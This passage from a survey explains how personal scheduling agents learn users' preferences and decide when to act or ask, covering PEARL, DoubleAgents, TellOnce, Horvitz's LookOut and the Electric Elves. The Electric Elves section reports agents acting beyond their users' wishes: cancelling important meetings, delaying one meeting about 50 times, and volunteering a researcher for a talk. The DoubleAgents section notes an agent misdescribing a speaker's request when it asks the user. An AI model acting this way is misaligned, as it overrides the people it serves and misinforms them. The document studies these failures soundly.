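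GPT-5's average ORD was 0.83. It got 65% of rounds right, and those score 1 each, assuming it accepted the event it ranked first. The rounds it got wrong must then have averaged about 0.5, the score for ranking the right event third of five, so most of its mistakes were not near misses.

The models also improved little over the year. GPT-5's error reduction rate was 0.09, and Qwen3-30B-Think had the best rate, 0.16. Prompting a model to review its past rounds before answering produced a rate of −0.16. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues varied the history from one past round to 20. Longer histories had no consistent effect and sometimes made the results worse.

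These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because each model could see only the last 20 rounds. From round 21 on, each new clash replaces an old one, so there is little reason to expect a model that keeps no notes to do better in round 100 than in round 25. The experiment shows that these models learned little from 20 examples, but it didn't test what they would learn from 100.

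### PEARL

Li and colleagues' own method, PEARL, gives the model a list called the *Strategy Hub* for recording what it has learned, and trains the model to use it. The list starts empty and can hold up to ten short strategies in plain language. In each round, the model can read and rewrite the list before deciding. For Ana, an entry might be "Client calls beat internal one-to-ones, except when Dev has a board presentation coming up". The list stays available after the clashes it was based on have dropped out of the history.

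PEARL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts with the highest rewards. It combines four rewards in each round.

| Reward | What earns it | Weight in round *t* of *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Giving an answer in a valid form | Fixed |
| Decision | Accepting the right event | Fixed |
| Ranking | Placing the right event near the top, scored by ORD | 0.5 × *t*/*N* |
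| Strategy list | Making valid use of the list | 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*N*) |

Training sequences last 20 rounds. In round 2, using the list has a weight of 0.45 and ranking has a weight of 0.05. By round 18, the two weights have swapped. Early on, the model can't yet infer the user's priorities, so it is most useful for it to take notes, which it should apply in later rounds.

The strategy reward pays for using the list, whether or not the strategies on it are any good. PEARL therefore has to connect a note made in round 3 with the decisions that depend on it later. It does this by crediting each round with its own reward plus the rewards of all later rounds, which may count for slightly less the further away they are. The model makes several attempts at the same user's sequence, and training compares each attempt's total from round 3 onwards with the other attempts' totals from round 3 onwards:

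advantage = (this attempt's total − average total) / standard deviation of the totals

Suppose four attempts have totals of 6, 8, 8 and 10. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the model more likely to act in round 3 as it did in the best attempt, and less likely to act as it did in the worst. Li and colleagues repeat the calculation for every round because the weights change and early totals are much noisier. If they used a single average for the whole sequence, the later rounds could dominate the training.

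They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average error rate | Error reduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | −0.03 |
| Untrained, with the strategy list | 41% | 0.05 |
| Supervised training on the right answers | 27% | 0.33 |
| PEARL | 12% | 0.76 |

So a memory was little help to a model that had not learned to use it. PEARL made about a quarter as many mistakes at the end of the year as at the beginning. If its errors fell steadily, an average error rate of 12% would mean a drop from roughly 19% to 5%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from reinforcement learning, because no version used reinforcement learning without the list.

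It is also unclear how much PEARL learned about each individual. Li and colleagues generated calendars for 40 users in four organisations and split the users at random into training and validation sets. The priority principles are set by role, so a model can learn in training what lab heads usually prioritise and apply it to a new lab head. That would be useful to an agent, but it is different from learning about Ana. PEARL must also have learned something during the test year, since memorised rules would have worked equally well from the first round. But the training helps explain how such a small model beat GPT-5, which was not trained on these calendars.

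### Newer models and real people

Li and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a broader task. Forty-two people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in situations such as work, meals and travel. The study then tested how well 54 models could predict the answers from the logs.

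Without a log, the models answered 35% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. With the full log, GPT-6 Astra did best at 55.0%, up from 51.2% with only the first 14 days. GPT-5 went from 44.7% to 43.4%, a difference small enough to be noise. So the finding that longer histories don't help may already be out of date for the best models, although Astra still got almost half of the questions wrong.

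About half the events in the logs were synthetic, which weakens the result. Another model wrote them to fill gaps, using a summary of each person's survey answers and adding behaviour that hinted at those answers. When the researchers removed these events, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 49.1% to 38.1%, 3.4 points above its score with no log. Most of Gemini's gain from the log therefore came from the synthetic events, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that these events strengthened a signal that was already there. They did not report the same check for Astra.

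As with norms, an agent can know a preference and still not act on it. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who loves spicy food and has just had a wisdom tooth removed. An agent that can recall the operation when asked may still order a spicy dinner.

Song and colleagues tested this with 6,962 tasks based on synthetic histories, in which only about one exchange in a hundred was relevant. GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9. DeepSeek's score rose to 81.9 when it ran inside an agent that searched the history for habits, trade-offs and past complaints, then used what it found to plan before acting.

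An agent can also count the user's past choices outside the language model. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested this on agents choosing which skill to use for a request. Combining a language model with a statistical record worked better than putting memories into the model's prompt. The record alone did badly when users asked for something explicitly, because it couldn't interpret the words. If Ana wrote "keep Dev's slot this time", an agent that relied only on counts would move the meeting anyway.

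### Why a past choice can mislead

All these methods assume, at least in part, that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. Ana has moved Dev's meeting twice, perhaps because she ranks clients above Dev. But Ben may have told her to move it, or she may have accepted the first slot her calendar suggested. She may also have made both moves before Dev joined her main project, when the meetings mattered less. Her calendar would look the same in every case, but the right choice for Thursday could differ. If Ben forced the earlier moves, Ana may be especially keen to protect this meeting.

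Even if Ana freely chose both moves, an agent that learns from repetition will mistakenly treat them as evidence that she would accept a third, although they make a third harder to justify. The agent could learn that Ana takes turns giving way, but only if it tracks how many times each person has already done so.

Users don't always have settled preferences for an agent to learn. Lawless and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often form their preferences while deciding. A user may realise that she wants a 15-minute break only when she sees more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. They also note that work calendars leave out power dynamics and personal commitments. Someone who declines every meeting at four may dislike late meetings or may be collecting a child from school, and the agent should treat a colleague's urgent request differently in each case.

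CalConflictBench cannot measure any of this, because its right answers come from written principles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these principles omit mood, fatigue, stress and interpersonal dynamics. The benchmark's invented users also keep the same principles all year and never regret a choice. PEARL's 12% error rate is for recovering these users' fixed rules, so it could do considerably worse with Ana.

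In one of the benchmark's cases, the "right answer" is debatable. A doctor's appointment clashes with a meeting about a medium-severity software incident. GPT-5 chose the doctor, which the benchmark counts as correct. Qwen3-32B chose the meeting, reasoning that medical visits are usually easy to rebook. Li and colleagues object that appointments are often hard to move, whereas coworkers can share notes after a meeting. That is a sensible default, but it may not hold if the appointment is a routine check-up and the user is the only engineer who understands the failing system. Both models based their choices on what such events are usually like, and neither cited the user's past decisions.

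When the records conflict, a careful agent should notice and hold back. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested models on 541 cases in which a preference depended on context, a habit kept changing or two sources disagreed, and the request did not show which record applied. The models were better at noticing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking a useful question. Automatic memory systems made this worse because they often kept a fact but lost its context, date or source. Ana's agent, for example, might store "moves Dev for clients" instead of "moved Dev twice for Chloe while her contract was up for renewal". *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) similarly found that four memory systems could not reliably track how much independence a user wanted the agent to have as this varied by context and over time.

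The record also gets less reliable once the agent starts making decisions. If it takes Ana's silence as approval, its own guesses enter her history and it later treats them as evidence of her priorities. A designer can prevent this by labelling each decision with who made it and having the agent learn only from Ana's. But an agent that handles most of her clashes will then see few new examples and have to rely more on her edits to its drafts and plans, and on her answers when it is unsure enough to ask.

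## Turning the user's corrections into rules the agent can reuse

Suppose Ana's agent drafts a message telling Dev that their meeting "has moved to Friday", and Ana changes this to "could we do Friday instead?" before the agent sends it. Her edit is better evidence of what she wants than either of the earlier postponements, because she made it herself, to this particular message, after seeing the agent's wording. The agent still has to work out when to apply the correction again. Ana may want it to ask instead of announce whenever it moves a meeting, only when the meeting is with Dev, or only this once.

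If the agent writes down its guess as a plain-language rule, Ana can read and fix it. PEARL's strategy list also has plain-language rules, but the model writes them for its own use.

### Why people need to see a draft

Ana probably can't write all her rules in advance. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) explains why, using a distinction from economics about what a buyer needs before forming a preference. For *search features*, such as price, the buyer only has to be asked. For *experience features*, the buyer needs examples, because people recognise what they like when they see it. For *credence features*, the buyer first needs an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

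In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. If they were unsure, they could ask for examples or an explanation, and everyone did so for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of cases where they had asked for an explanation. Only one feature fell into the same class for everyone, so a designer can't determine in advance which questions a user will be able to answer.

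Ana's request divides in a similar way. She can say right away that she needs an hour. She may not know how apologetic she wants to sound to Dev until she reads a draft that apologizes too much. She can't say whether to move one meeting or the whole weekly series until someone explains that changing the series sends Dev a notice about every future date.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests drafting an outline of the whole result when the scope is unclear, and a short finished sample when the depth or tone is unclear. For Ana, the outline would be a plan ("ask Dev about Friday, then offer Chloe Thursday") and the sample would be the message to Dev. The agent should show her the plan first, since better wording won't help if she wouldn't have asked Dev to move.

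A draft can also shape the preference it is supposed to reveal. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, discuss the worry that people who edit a draft stop once it is acceptable, even if it is still far from what they would have written themselves. If the agent always opens by proposing to move Dev, Ana's edits will mostly be about how to move Dev. In a writing study, *DiscoverLLM* (2026) found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of 75 conversations. This suggests that an agent can learn from early corrections, because later ones will mostly refine them. But there would also be few reversals if the first draft had anchored people.

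### The loop in DoubleAgents

Long and colleagues at Columbia University built DoubleAgents, a seminar-organising agent designed around drafts and corrections. An organiser has to fill a list of dates with speakers who are busy, give vague answers or don't reply, and who are doing the organiser a favour by coming. Organisers' habits also differ, for example in whether they send a reminder after two days or a week.

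The design of DoubleAgents is based on the idea that people come to trust others by watching them behave reliably in varied situations. It also borrows from Constitutional AI, which trains language models to criticise and revise their own answers against a written list of principles. DoubleAgents works from a written list too, but the organiser can edit it. It shows these rules on one screen with the message history, a calendar and a grid of speakers and dates, so the organiser can see what the agent is working from.

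Each round starts with a summary of the current state, such as which dates are filled and when the agent last wrote to each speaker. The agent then selects the policies that fit this state. A policy is a rule in plain language about how to act in a kind of situation, and DoubleAgents comes with six, based on challenges that five experts identified. They tell the agent to

- begin by asking every speaker about every date;
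- ask for more dates when a speaker offers only a few;
- follow up every two working days;
- stop after three messages without a reply;
- accept a vague answer for now and confirm it just before assigning the date;
- give faculty priority over students, and ask students to be more flexible.

The agent uses the selected policies to propose a plan, break it into actions and draft the emails. The user can approve, edit or regenerate the result at each step. After an edit, a language model compares the two versions and writes a short note about the difference for the agent to consult in later rounds. For emails, the notes cover only style and format, because the agent can learn little from a changed date about how the user likes to write.

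The corrections end up controlling three different things.

| Form | What it controls | What Ana might write |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The plan | Client calls can take the place of one-to-ones if the other person agrees |
| Email template | The wording | When asking a colleague to move, suggest two other times |
| Stop hook | When the agent must pause | Ask me before moving the same person's meeting a third time |

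Policies stay on screen, where the user can change or delete them. The notes on edits are less visible, and a note can easily record too little. In the paper's running example, an invented PhD student called Lee deletes a planned email to Student X, perhaps because Student X's earlier replies were vague. The note records only the deletion, so the agent could conclude that Lee has had enough of Student X, or that Lee wants fewer students. The instructions for notes on emails sensibly tell the model not to guess at motives, but the agent eventually has to guess in order to use the note.

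Gröner and Chiou saw a simpler version of this problem. Their system also kept a running list of preferences inferred from edits, in this case to article summaries. It correctly noted that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but the next summaries were no shorter because the note didn't include the lengths of the old and new versions.

### A speaker who asks to present by video

Lee invites Prof. B, who replies the same day and asks whether she could present over Zoom for more flexibility. None of the six policies covers the format of a talk. A separate component, the edge-case detector, compares each reply with the policies and flags this one. The agent then asks Lee whether to offer Zoom or insist on a talk in person. Lee answers that the seminar prefers in-person talks because the audience may be large. The agent proposes an email to Prof. B based on this answer, drafts it,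 and sends it after Lee approves.

Lee's answer and the email to Prof. B fit several rules: all talks are in person, talks with a large audience are in person, or Lee prefers talks in person but would accept video to avoid losing a speaker. These rules lead to different replies when somebody else asks, as Student X does about Zoom on the same day. If Student X's talk will draw a small audience, the first rule means no and the second allows a yes. Lee gave the audience as the reason, so the agent can narrow down the rules, but only if it stores the reason along with the decision.

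More subtly, the agent's question to Lee presents Prof. B's preference as an obstacle. She wrote that Zoom would be more flexible for her, but the question describes her as having "circumstances preventing in-person attendance". Lee can open the original email, but someone who answered from the question alone would have thought they were turning down a speaker who couldn't travel. A rule based on that answer would be stricter than Lee intended, and nobody reading it later would see why.

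### Rehearsing with simulated invitees

Before DoubleAgents writes to real people, the user can practise on simulated ones. The user writes a short persona for each speaker, and a language model uses it to decide whether to reply to the agent's emails, ask a question or wait.

Simulation can reveal that a reasonable rule has a bad result. Prof. A's persona, for instance, describes a busy professor who normally needs three follow-up emails before replying. The agent's policy is to stop after three messages without a reply. If the original invitation counts as one of them, the agent gives up one message too early and loses the most famous person on the list. An organiser who sees this in a simulation can add an exception without losing a real invitee. All ten participants in the lab study said the simulated cases helped them gain confidence in the system. One said that requests for funding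 and new dates had forced her to think about how she would handle them in real life.

However, the organiser can't learn much from the simulated invitees about what the real ones think. If Ana describes Dev as easy-going, the simulated Dev will happily accept Friday, and Ana won't learn whether the real Dev minds. The simulated speakers are also prompted not to ask very specific questions, such as ones about equipment, so an organiser won't find out that the agent has no rule for such questions.

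Language models also tend to be easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in a customer-service test. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike, gave more of their information up front, and were less likely to object when the agent made a mistake. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o, which writes the simulated speakers' emails in DoubleAgents, scored 71.2. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

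Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers were more polite than real ones, asked more questions and exposed different failures. The agent did better with simulated customers than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest tasks. The simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well.

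Both studies simulated customers, who want the agent to succeed because they want a refund or a flight. A speaker who receives an unexpected invitation has much less reason to be patient, so simulated invitees could differ from real ones even more than simulated customers do.

### Tests of the two main components

Long and colleagues tested policy selection on 30 situations from their user study, and counted a policy as correct if the user had approved it at the time. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of selected policies that are correct) with recall (the share of correct policies that the agent selected):

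F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two policies are correct and the agent selects both plus an incorrect one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The model's F1 averaged 0.70 when it had a written summary of the situation. It scored 0.27 with only a list of speakers who had not replied, 0.11 with only a list of filled and unfilled dates, and 0.27 with both lists.

The paper attributes the difference to the summary, but of the prompts printed in its appendix, only the summary version includes the text of the policies. The other three contain an instruction to choose from "the following coordination policies" with no policies listed. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, the comparison mainly shows that a model chooses policies better when it can read them. The 0.70 is still evidence of how well the system itself works, though it may be too high. The correct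 answers were policies that users had approved in DoubleAgents sessions, including any doubtful suggestions they accepted without much thought.

The second test measured how well a model detects replies that no policy covers. Given the policies and some worked examples, the model judged 93% of 100 messages correctly. With the examples but no policies it judged 88% correctly, and with neither, 79%. GPT-5 wrote the messages, half of which needed the user's attention. They describe 20 situations, each in the voices of five people, such as a famous professor or a close friend. The difference between 88% and 93% is therefore only five messages, the number written for a single situation. The version that scored 79% also had much shorter instructions, which didn't explain which problems are routine, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

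### What users reported, and what they did

Ten people from a university community, aged 21 to 30, used DoubleAgents in two sessions on different days. All of them already used AI tools daily. In each session they spent 40 minutes assigning four simulated speakers to four dates. Their average trust in AI systems to act on their behalf rose from 3.20 out of 7 before the first session to 5.00 after the second. Their comfort with letting the AI both draft and send the first invitations rose from about 3 to about 4.5.

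Emails to clear up a misunderstanding or an unusual request were the exception. Comfort with letting the AI send these without approval rose from 3.0 to 3.9 after the first session and stayed there, which the paper describes as little change. One participant said that needing clarification meant the AI had run into something outside the plan, and that AI is "very good at pretending like it knows what it is talking about". People apparently became more willing to delegate emails that follow a rule but remained wary of delegating those that don't, which is a reasonable way to use such a system.

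The paper marks changes in the ratings as significant from *p* < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. With 15 features rated, one or two would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. Most of the ratings went up, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but familiarity could. People usually get more comfortable with software the second time they use it, and the study had no second group using another system, or using DoubleAgents without its policies or rehearsal. It was also a simulation, so a badly judged email had no real social consequences.

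More importantly, a user's comfort and trust don't show that the agent follows the user's intent. An agent that explains itself well but makes poor choices could earn the same ratings. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), in which AI turned people's descriptions of a quality into functions for ranking items, acknowledges the same gap. It measured what participants thought of the functions but didn't independently check whether the functions captured what they wanted. For DoubleAgents, researchers could have asked organisers to write down what they would do before seeing the agent's plan, then compared the two. They could also have checked whether the agent's plans were closer to the organisers' own in the second session than in the first.

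Fewer edits can mean that the system has learned a user's preferences, but people also stop editing when they get tired. One participant reported making fewer edits in the second session because the system had picked up her phrasing. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment with 30 people, only the group whose system kept a list of preferences made smaller changes by the end. But when the researchers read the edits, they found signs of fatigue, as everyone in that group seemed to be cutting whole sentences and rewriting almost nothing.

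Long and colleagues then had two organisers use DoubleAgents for real events. The system asks for confirmation at every step, so the deployments show that it can help with real invitations under supervision, but not what would happen if it ran unsupervised.

One of them was filling ten dates from a list of 23 possible speakers. Setup took her four days and five meetings, partly because much of the relevant history was outside the system. One speaker had already discussed Fridays with a previous organiser, but the seminar had since moved to Thursdays. Another had discussed the seminar with her on Discord. She wrote to nine people, and the first three to reply were all available on the same dates, a harder conflict than any in her rehearsal. DoubleAgents suggested asking two of the three for more dates while waiting for the others to reply. She was busy and waited three days before acting,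 one day longer than the policy specified.

The other organiser sent five emails inviting panellists to a workshop. When an email was too long to fit on the screen, he approved it without reading to the end. This may have been sensible, because he had refined the template in rehearsal. But it means an approval is weak evidence that the user agreed with the details, so an agent that learns from approvals should give them less weight than edits.

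### Rules that conflict, spread or go stale

In a typical problem for DoubleAgents, the organiser's policy was to respond after two days, but she took three. The agent could change the policy to three days or treat the delay as a sign of a busy week. If it changes the policy and she was just busy, it will respond too slowly to every speaker from then on.

Long and colleagues say little about how to resolve conflicts between policies. The agent can select several at once, but the paper describes no order of precedence, so the planning model has to reconcile them and the user has to notice if it does so badly. For example, Ana might have one policy that lets client calls replace one-to-ones and another that protects Dev's meetings before a board presentation, and both would apply in the week of the presentation.

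The edge-case detector doesn't solve this, since it looks for situations that no policy covers. Its instructions even list conflicting availability as routine, something the agent can handle itself. If Ana had a policy that put managers and clients first, like the one that puts faculty before students, it would cover moving Dev, and the agent would have no reason to stop at the third move. A stop hook that counts the moves would catch the problem, but Ana might not think to write one until Dev complains.

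*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more developed way for coding agents to manage rules. When a user corrects the agent, TellOnce extracts the behaviour the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task. If a correction's meaning or scope is unclear, it leaves the rule inactive. It compares new feedback with the existing rules and may revise or replace one, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.

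TellOnce also checks whether the agent follows the rules, because putting a rule in the prompt is often not enough. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 tasks taken from one person's history of correcting coding agents. Without rules, the models met 31.6% of that person's preferences. They met 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt and 54.0% with only the relevant ones, so selecting rules made little difference. When the rules stated where they applied and a checker compared the agent's work with them, the models met 70.1%.

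In a larger test with simulated users, agents learned from corrections and then did new tasks without any. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in every round when it had no memory, in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce, and in 81.5% with the best competing method. On travel planning, TellOnce led that method by only 3 points (12.6% against 15.6%).

Checking before acting is especially useful for coordination, where the agent can't take an email back. Some of Ana's rules would be easy to check, such as a limit on how many times she moves Dev's meeting, which a program can count. "Don't sound dismissive" requires another language model to judge the draft, and that model can also be wrong. TellOnce keeps rules until the user retracts them, which can be too long. If Ana tells her agent to protect Dev's meetings because of the board presentation, the rule needs an end date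 so that the agent doesn't keep applying it after the presentation. Zhou and colleagues tested changes to rules mainly in controlled trials of the component that handles them, so it is not clear how well the full system would work for a user whose preferences keep changing.

*Why Bother Me Again?* gives a sense of how often agents apply stored preferences in the wrong setting. Its four simulated users each had preferences about how an agent should help them, such as when to ask for confirmation, and some of these differed between work and private life. The most successful memory, a text file in which a model summarised what it had learned, raised the share of correct choices from 49.6% to 59.2%. But where a user wanted different things at work and in private, agents with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In 26.9% of these cases,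 agents with the file applied the preference from one setting to the other.

In one such case, a user asked in a private conversation to handle one task at a time. The file listed this under a general heading, and three of the four models then also handled tasks one at a time at work, where the user wanted related tasks grouped together. The file did help when preferences changed, but agents still made a mistake in most cases. They chose correctly both before and after a change 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% without a memory.

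A user who can read the rules, as in DoubleAgents, has a chance to correct a heading like that one. But Ana could easily approve "Client calls can take the place of one-to-ones if the other person agrees" without thinking of the week when Dev agrees only because refusing a manager is awkward. TellOnce already generates examples of a rule being followed, broken or irrelevant to test its automatic checks. An agent could also show some of these to the user, or list the past meetings that a new rule would have moved. *Let Me Clarify* suggests something similar for rankings. Someone might ask for essays with plenty of adjectives, then reconsider after reading the top-ranked ones.

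## Deciding when to act alone and when to ask the user

No set of rules covers every case, so Ana's agent will sometimes have to choose between acting on its best guess and interrupting her. Asking is safer, but if the agent asks about everything, she might as well arrange the meeting herself.

### Weighing a guess against a question

The standard way to make this choice comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a research prototype of an assistant at Microsoft that read the email a user had just opened and estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar with a draft appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. It chose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by how likely each result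 is.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent has read the user's intent correctly. Suppose a right action is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6, because it leads to the right action but costs the user some time and attention. If a wrong action costs *c*, then

value of acting = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The agent should act alone when this is more than 0.6, which means

*p* > (0.6 + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

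If a mistake would offend a client, *c* might be 4, and the agent should act only when *p* exceeds 0.92. If a mistake would only put an errand at the wrong time, and Ana can move it back, *c* might be 0.5, and *p* only needs to exceed 0.73. An agent that is 85% sure should move the errand but ask about the client.

With these numbers, asking is always better than doing nothing. That makes sense for Ana, who has requested a meeting, but LookOut's users hadn't requested anything, so a question could be just a nuisance. If an unwanted question has a value of −0.2, the expected value of asking is 0.6*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.25. Horvitz's full rule therefore has a lower threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

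The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Interrupting a user who is deep in other work is more disruptive, so the agent should be more confident before it acts unprompted. If Ana is on a plane and can't reply for hours, asking might be worth only 0.2, and the threshold for the client falls from 0.92 to 0.84. LookOut also had a cautious fallback for when it couldn't tell which day a message referred to: it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Ana's agent can similarly draft the message to Dev without sending it.

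A wrong guess by LookOut put an unwanted window on the user's screen, but one by Ana's agent could waste Dev's afternoon. Horvitz's rule is based on value to the user, so it includes Dev's loss only to the extent that Ana minds it. That loss is also hard to quantify. If moving Dev a third time counts as a loss of 1, the threshold for acting is 0.80, and if it counts as a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.92. An agent that is 85% sure would act in the first case and ask in the second.

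### What went wrong with the Electric Elves

While an agent waits for its user to answer, other people may be waiting too. The Electric Elves researchers learned this from using their own agents. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) describes a team of almost a dozen personal assistants that ran continuously for seven months. An earlier paper, *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues), describes about 15 agents. Nine of them each represented one person, and the others did shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights.

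Each personal agent was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It tracked its user's location using the calendar, a GPS device, infrared signals in the building and the user's computer activity. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. Friday could also order lunch and bid for its user in a weekly auction to choose the next presenter.

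The first Fridays learned decision trees, as Calendar Apprentice had. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, then asked what the user wanted and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It learned one tree for what to do and another for when to ask. But once Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues would sit in a meeting without knowing whether the user was coming.

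The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday followed the first tree if the user didn't reply within five minutes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list some of the results:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
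- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The time limit made Friday decide in exactly the cases where it had learned not to. The 50 delays had a different cause. A five-minute delay is minor, and Friday applied its rule correctly but never counted the earlier delays. An agent that judges each postponement of Dev's meeting separately would make the same mistake.

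Tambe and colleagues also drew lessons about privacy and office norms. The project's design made problems with both possible. Each Friday posted its user's location on a web page. Users could also watch the auctions that chose presenters, and in one of them a Friday's bid revealed that its user was able but unwilling to give the talk. Most people would have declined more tactfully. Even if every agent behaved responsibly, the auction could also pick the same person week after week. The researchers saw this as a reason to involve the human team leader, who might notice the unfairness.

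### Asking, waiting and buying time

The redesigned Fridays could hand a decision to the user and later take it back. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a *transfer-of-control strategy* and write it as a string of letters. H means the human decides, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements to buy time, usually by delaying the meeting. The failed time limit was H(5)A, in which the agent asked the user, waited five minutes, and then decided. With HDA, the agent asks, delays the meeting if it gets no answer, and decides only if there is still no answer.

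To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much waiting harms everyone else, and how much harm a delay does. The value of a decision at a given time is its quality minus the harm from waiting and delaying up to then. A strategy's expected utility is the average of this value over all the times when the user might reply.

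These estimates show why no fixed time limit worked. Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. H(5)A did well on decisions where the user's judgement was hardly better than Friday's, but very badly on those where the researchers estimated the user's to be about ten times as good.

The agent should stop waiting once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. Suppose Ana's decision would be 4 points better than her agent's, and she takes an hour to reply on average. If each hour of waiting makes the outcome 1 point worse for Ben and Chloe, the agent should keep waiting. If that rises to 6 points per hour as Chloe's week fills up, the agent should decide for itself.

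If the cost stayed at 1 per hour, the agent would wait forever, because the model assumes, for simplicity, that a user who has been silent all day is as likely to reply in the next hour as one who has just received the question. In practice, a long silence suggests that Ana is ill or missed the message, so the agent should lower its estimate of her chance of replying.

A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. It helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer or won't answer today. Scerri and colleagues also treat each repeated delay as more harmful, noting that delaying a meeting for the third time is much worse than delaying it once because the participants get more annoyed each time. Under this rule, Ana's agent would be less likely to move Dev again.

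The researchers built this into a *Markov decision process*, a model for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. In one resulting policy, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks them what to do. At the starting time, it waits, and if they still haven't arrived five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes. Users could also forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask, much like the stop hooks in DoubleAgents.

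The new Fridays made thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues judged those decisions consistently sensible. The researchers were assessing their own system in their own office, so this is not independent evidence. Still, the first version had failed badly in the same office.

Postponing a meeting was the cautious choice for Friday because it kept the other options open. Ana's agent can't postpone Dev's meeting while it waits for her answer, because whether to postpone it is what the agent needs to ask her. It could instead tell Chloe that Ana will confirm by tomorrow morning. The Elves also aimed to maximise the welfare of a whole research group, whereas Ana's agent works for her, and Chloe is from a different company.

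### Do language-model agents ask at the right time?

Friday's designers chose in advance which decisions it might need to ask about, but an agent built on a language model usually has to notice for itself that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 software and database tasks. They made three to five gaps in each task by removing facts or making the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who replied usefully only if the question was about one of the gaps.

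These are the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

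The GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini asked more often but less precisely. No model passed more than 9% of the software tasks, compared with 67% to 85% when they had full information. The pass rates somewhat exaggerate how often models miss gaps, because a model had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. A model that caught each gap 80% of the time would catch all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time. But even the best model in the table missed almost two in five gaps.

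Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied how late in a task a clarification still helps an agent. They left a fact out of the instructions and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. In one set of tasks, the success rate was 0.40 for agents that never learned a missing goal and 0.80 for agents that knew it from the start. The rate was 0.78 when agents learned the goal after 10% of the work and 0.50 when they learned it after 30%. After 70%, the clarification no longer helped. Clarifications about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in software tasks with a missing constraint, agents did better with a clarification at 90% (0.68) than with none (0.56).

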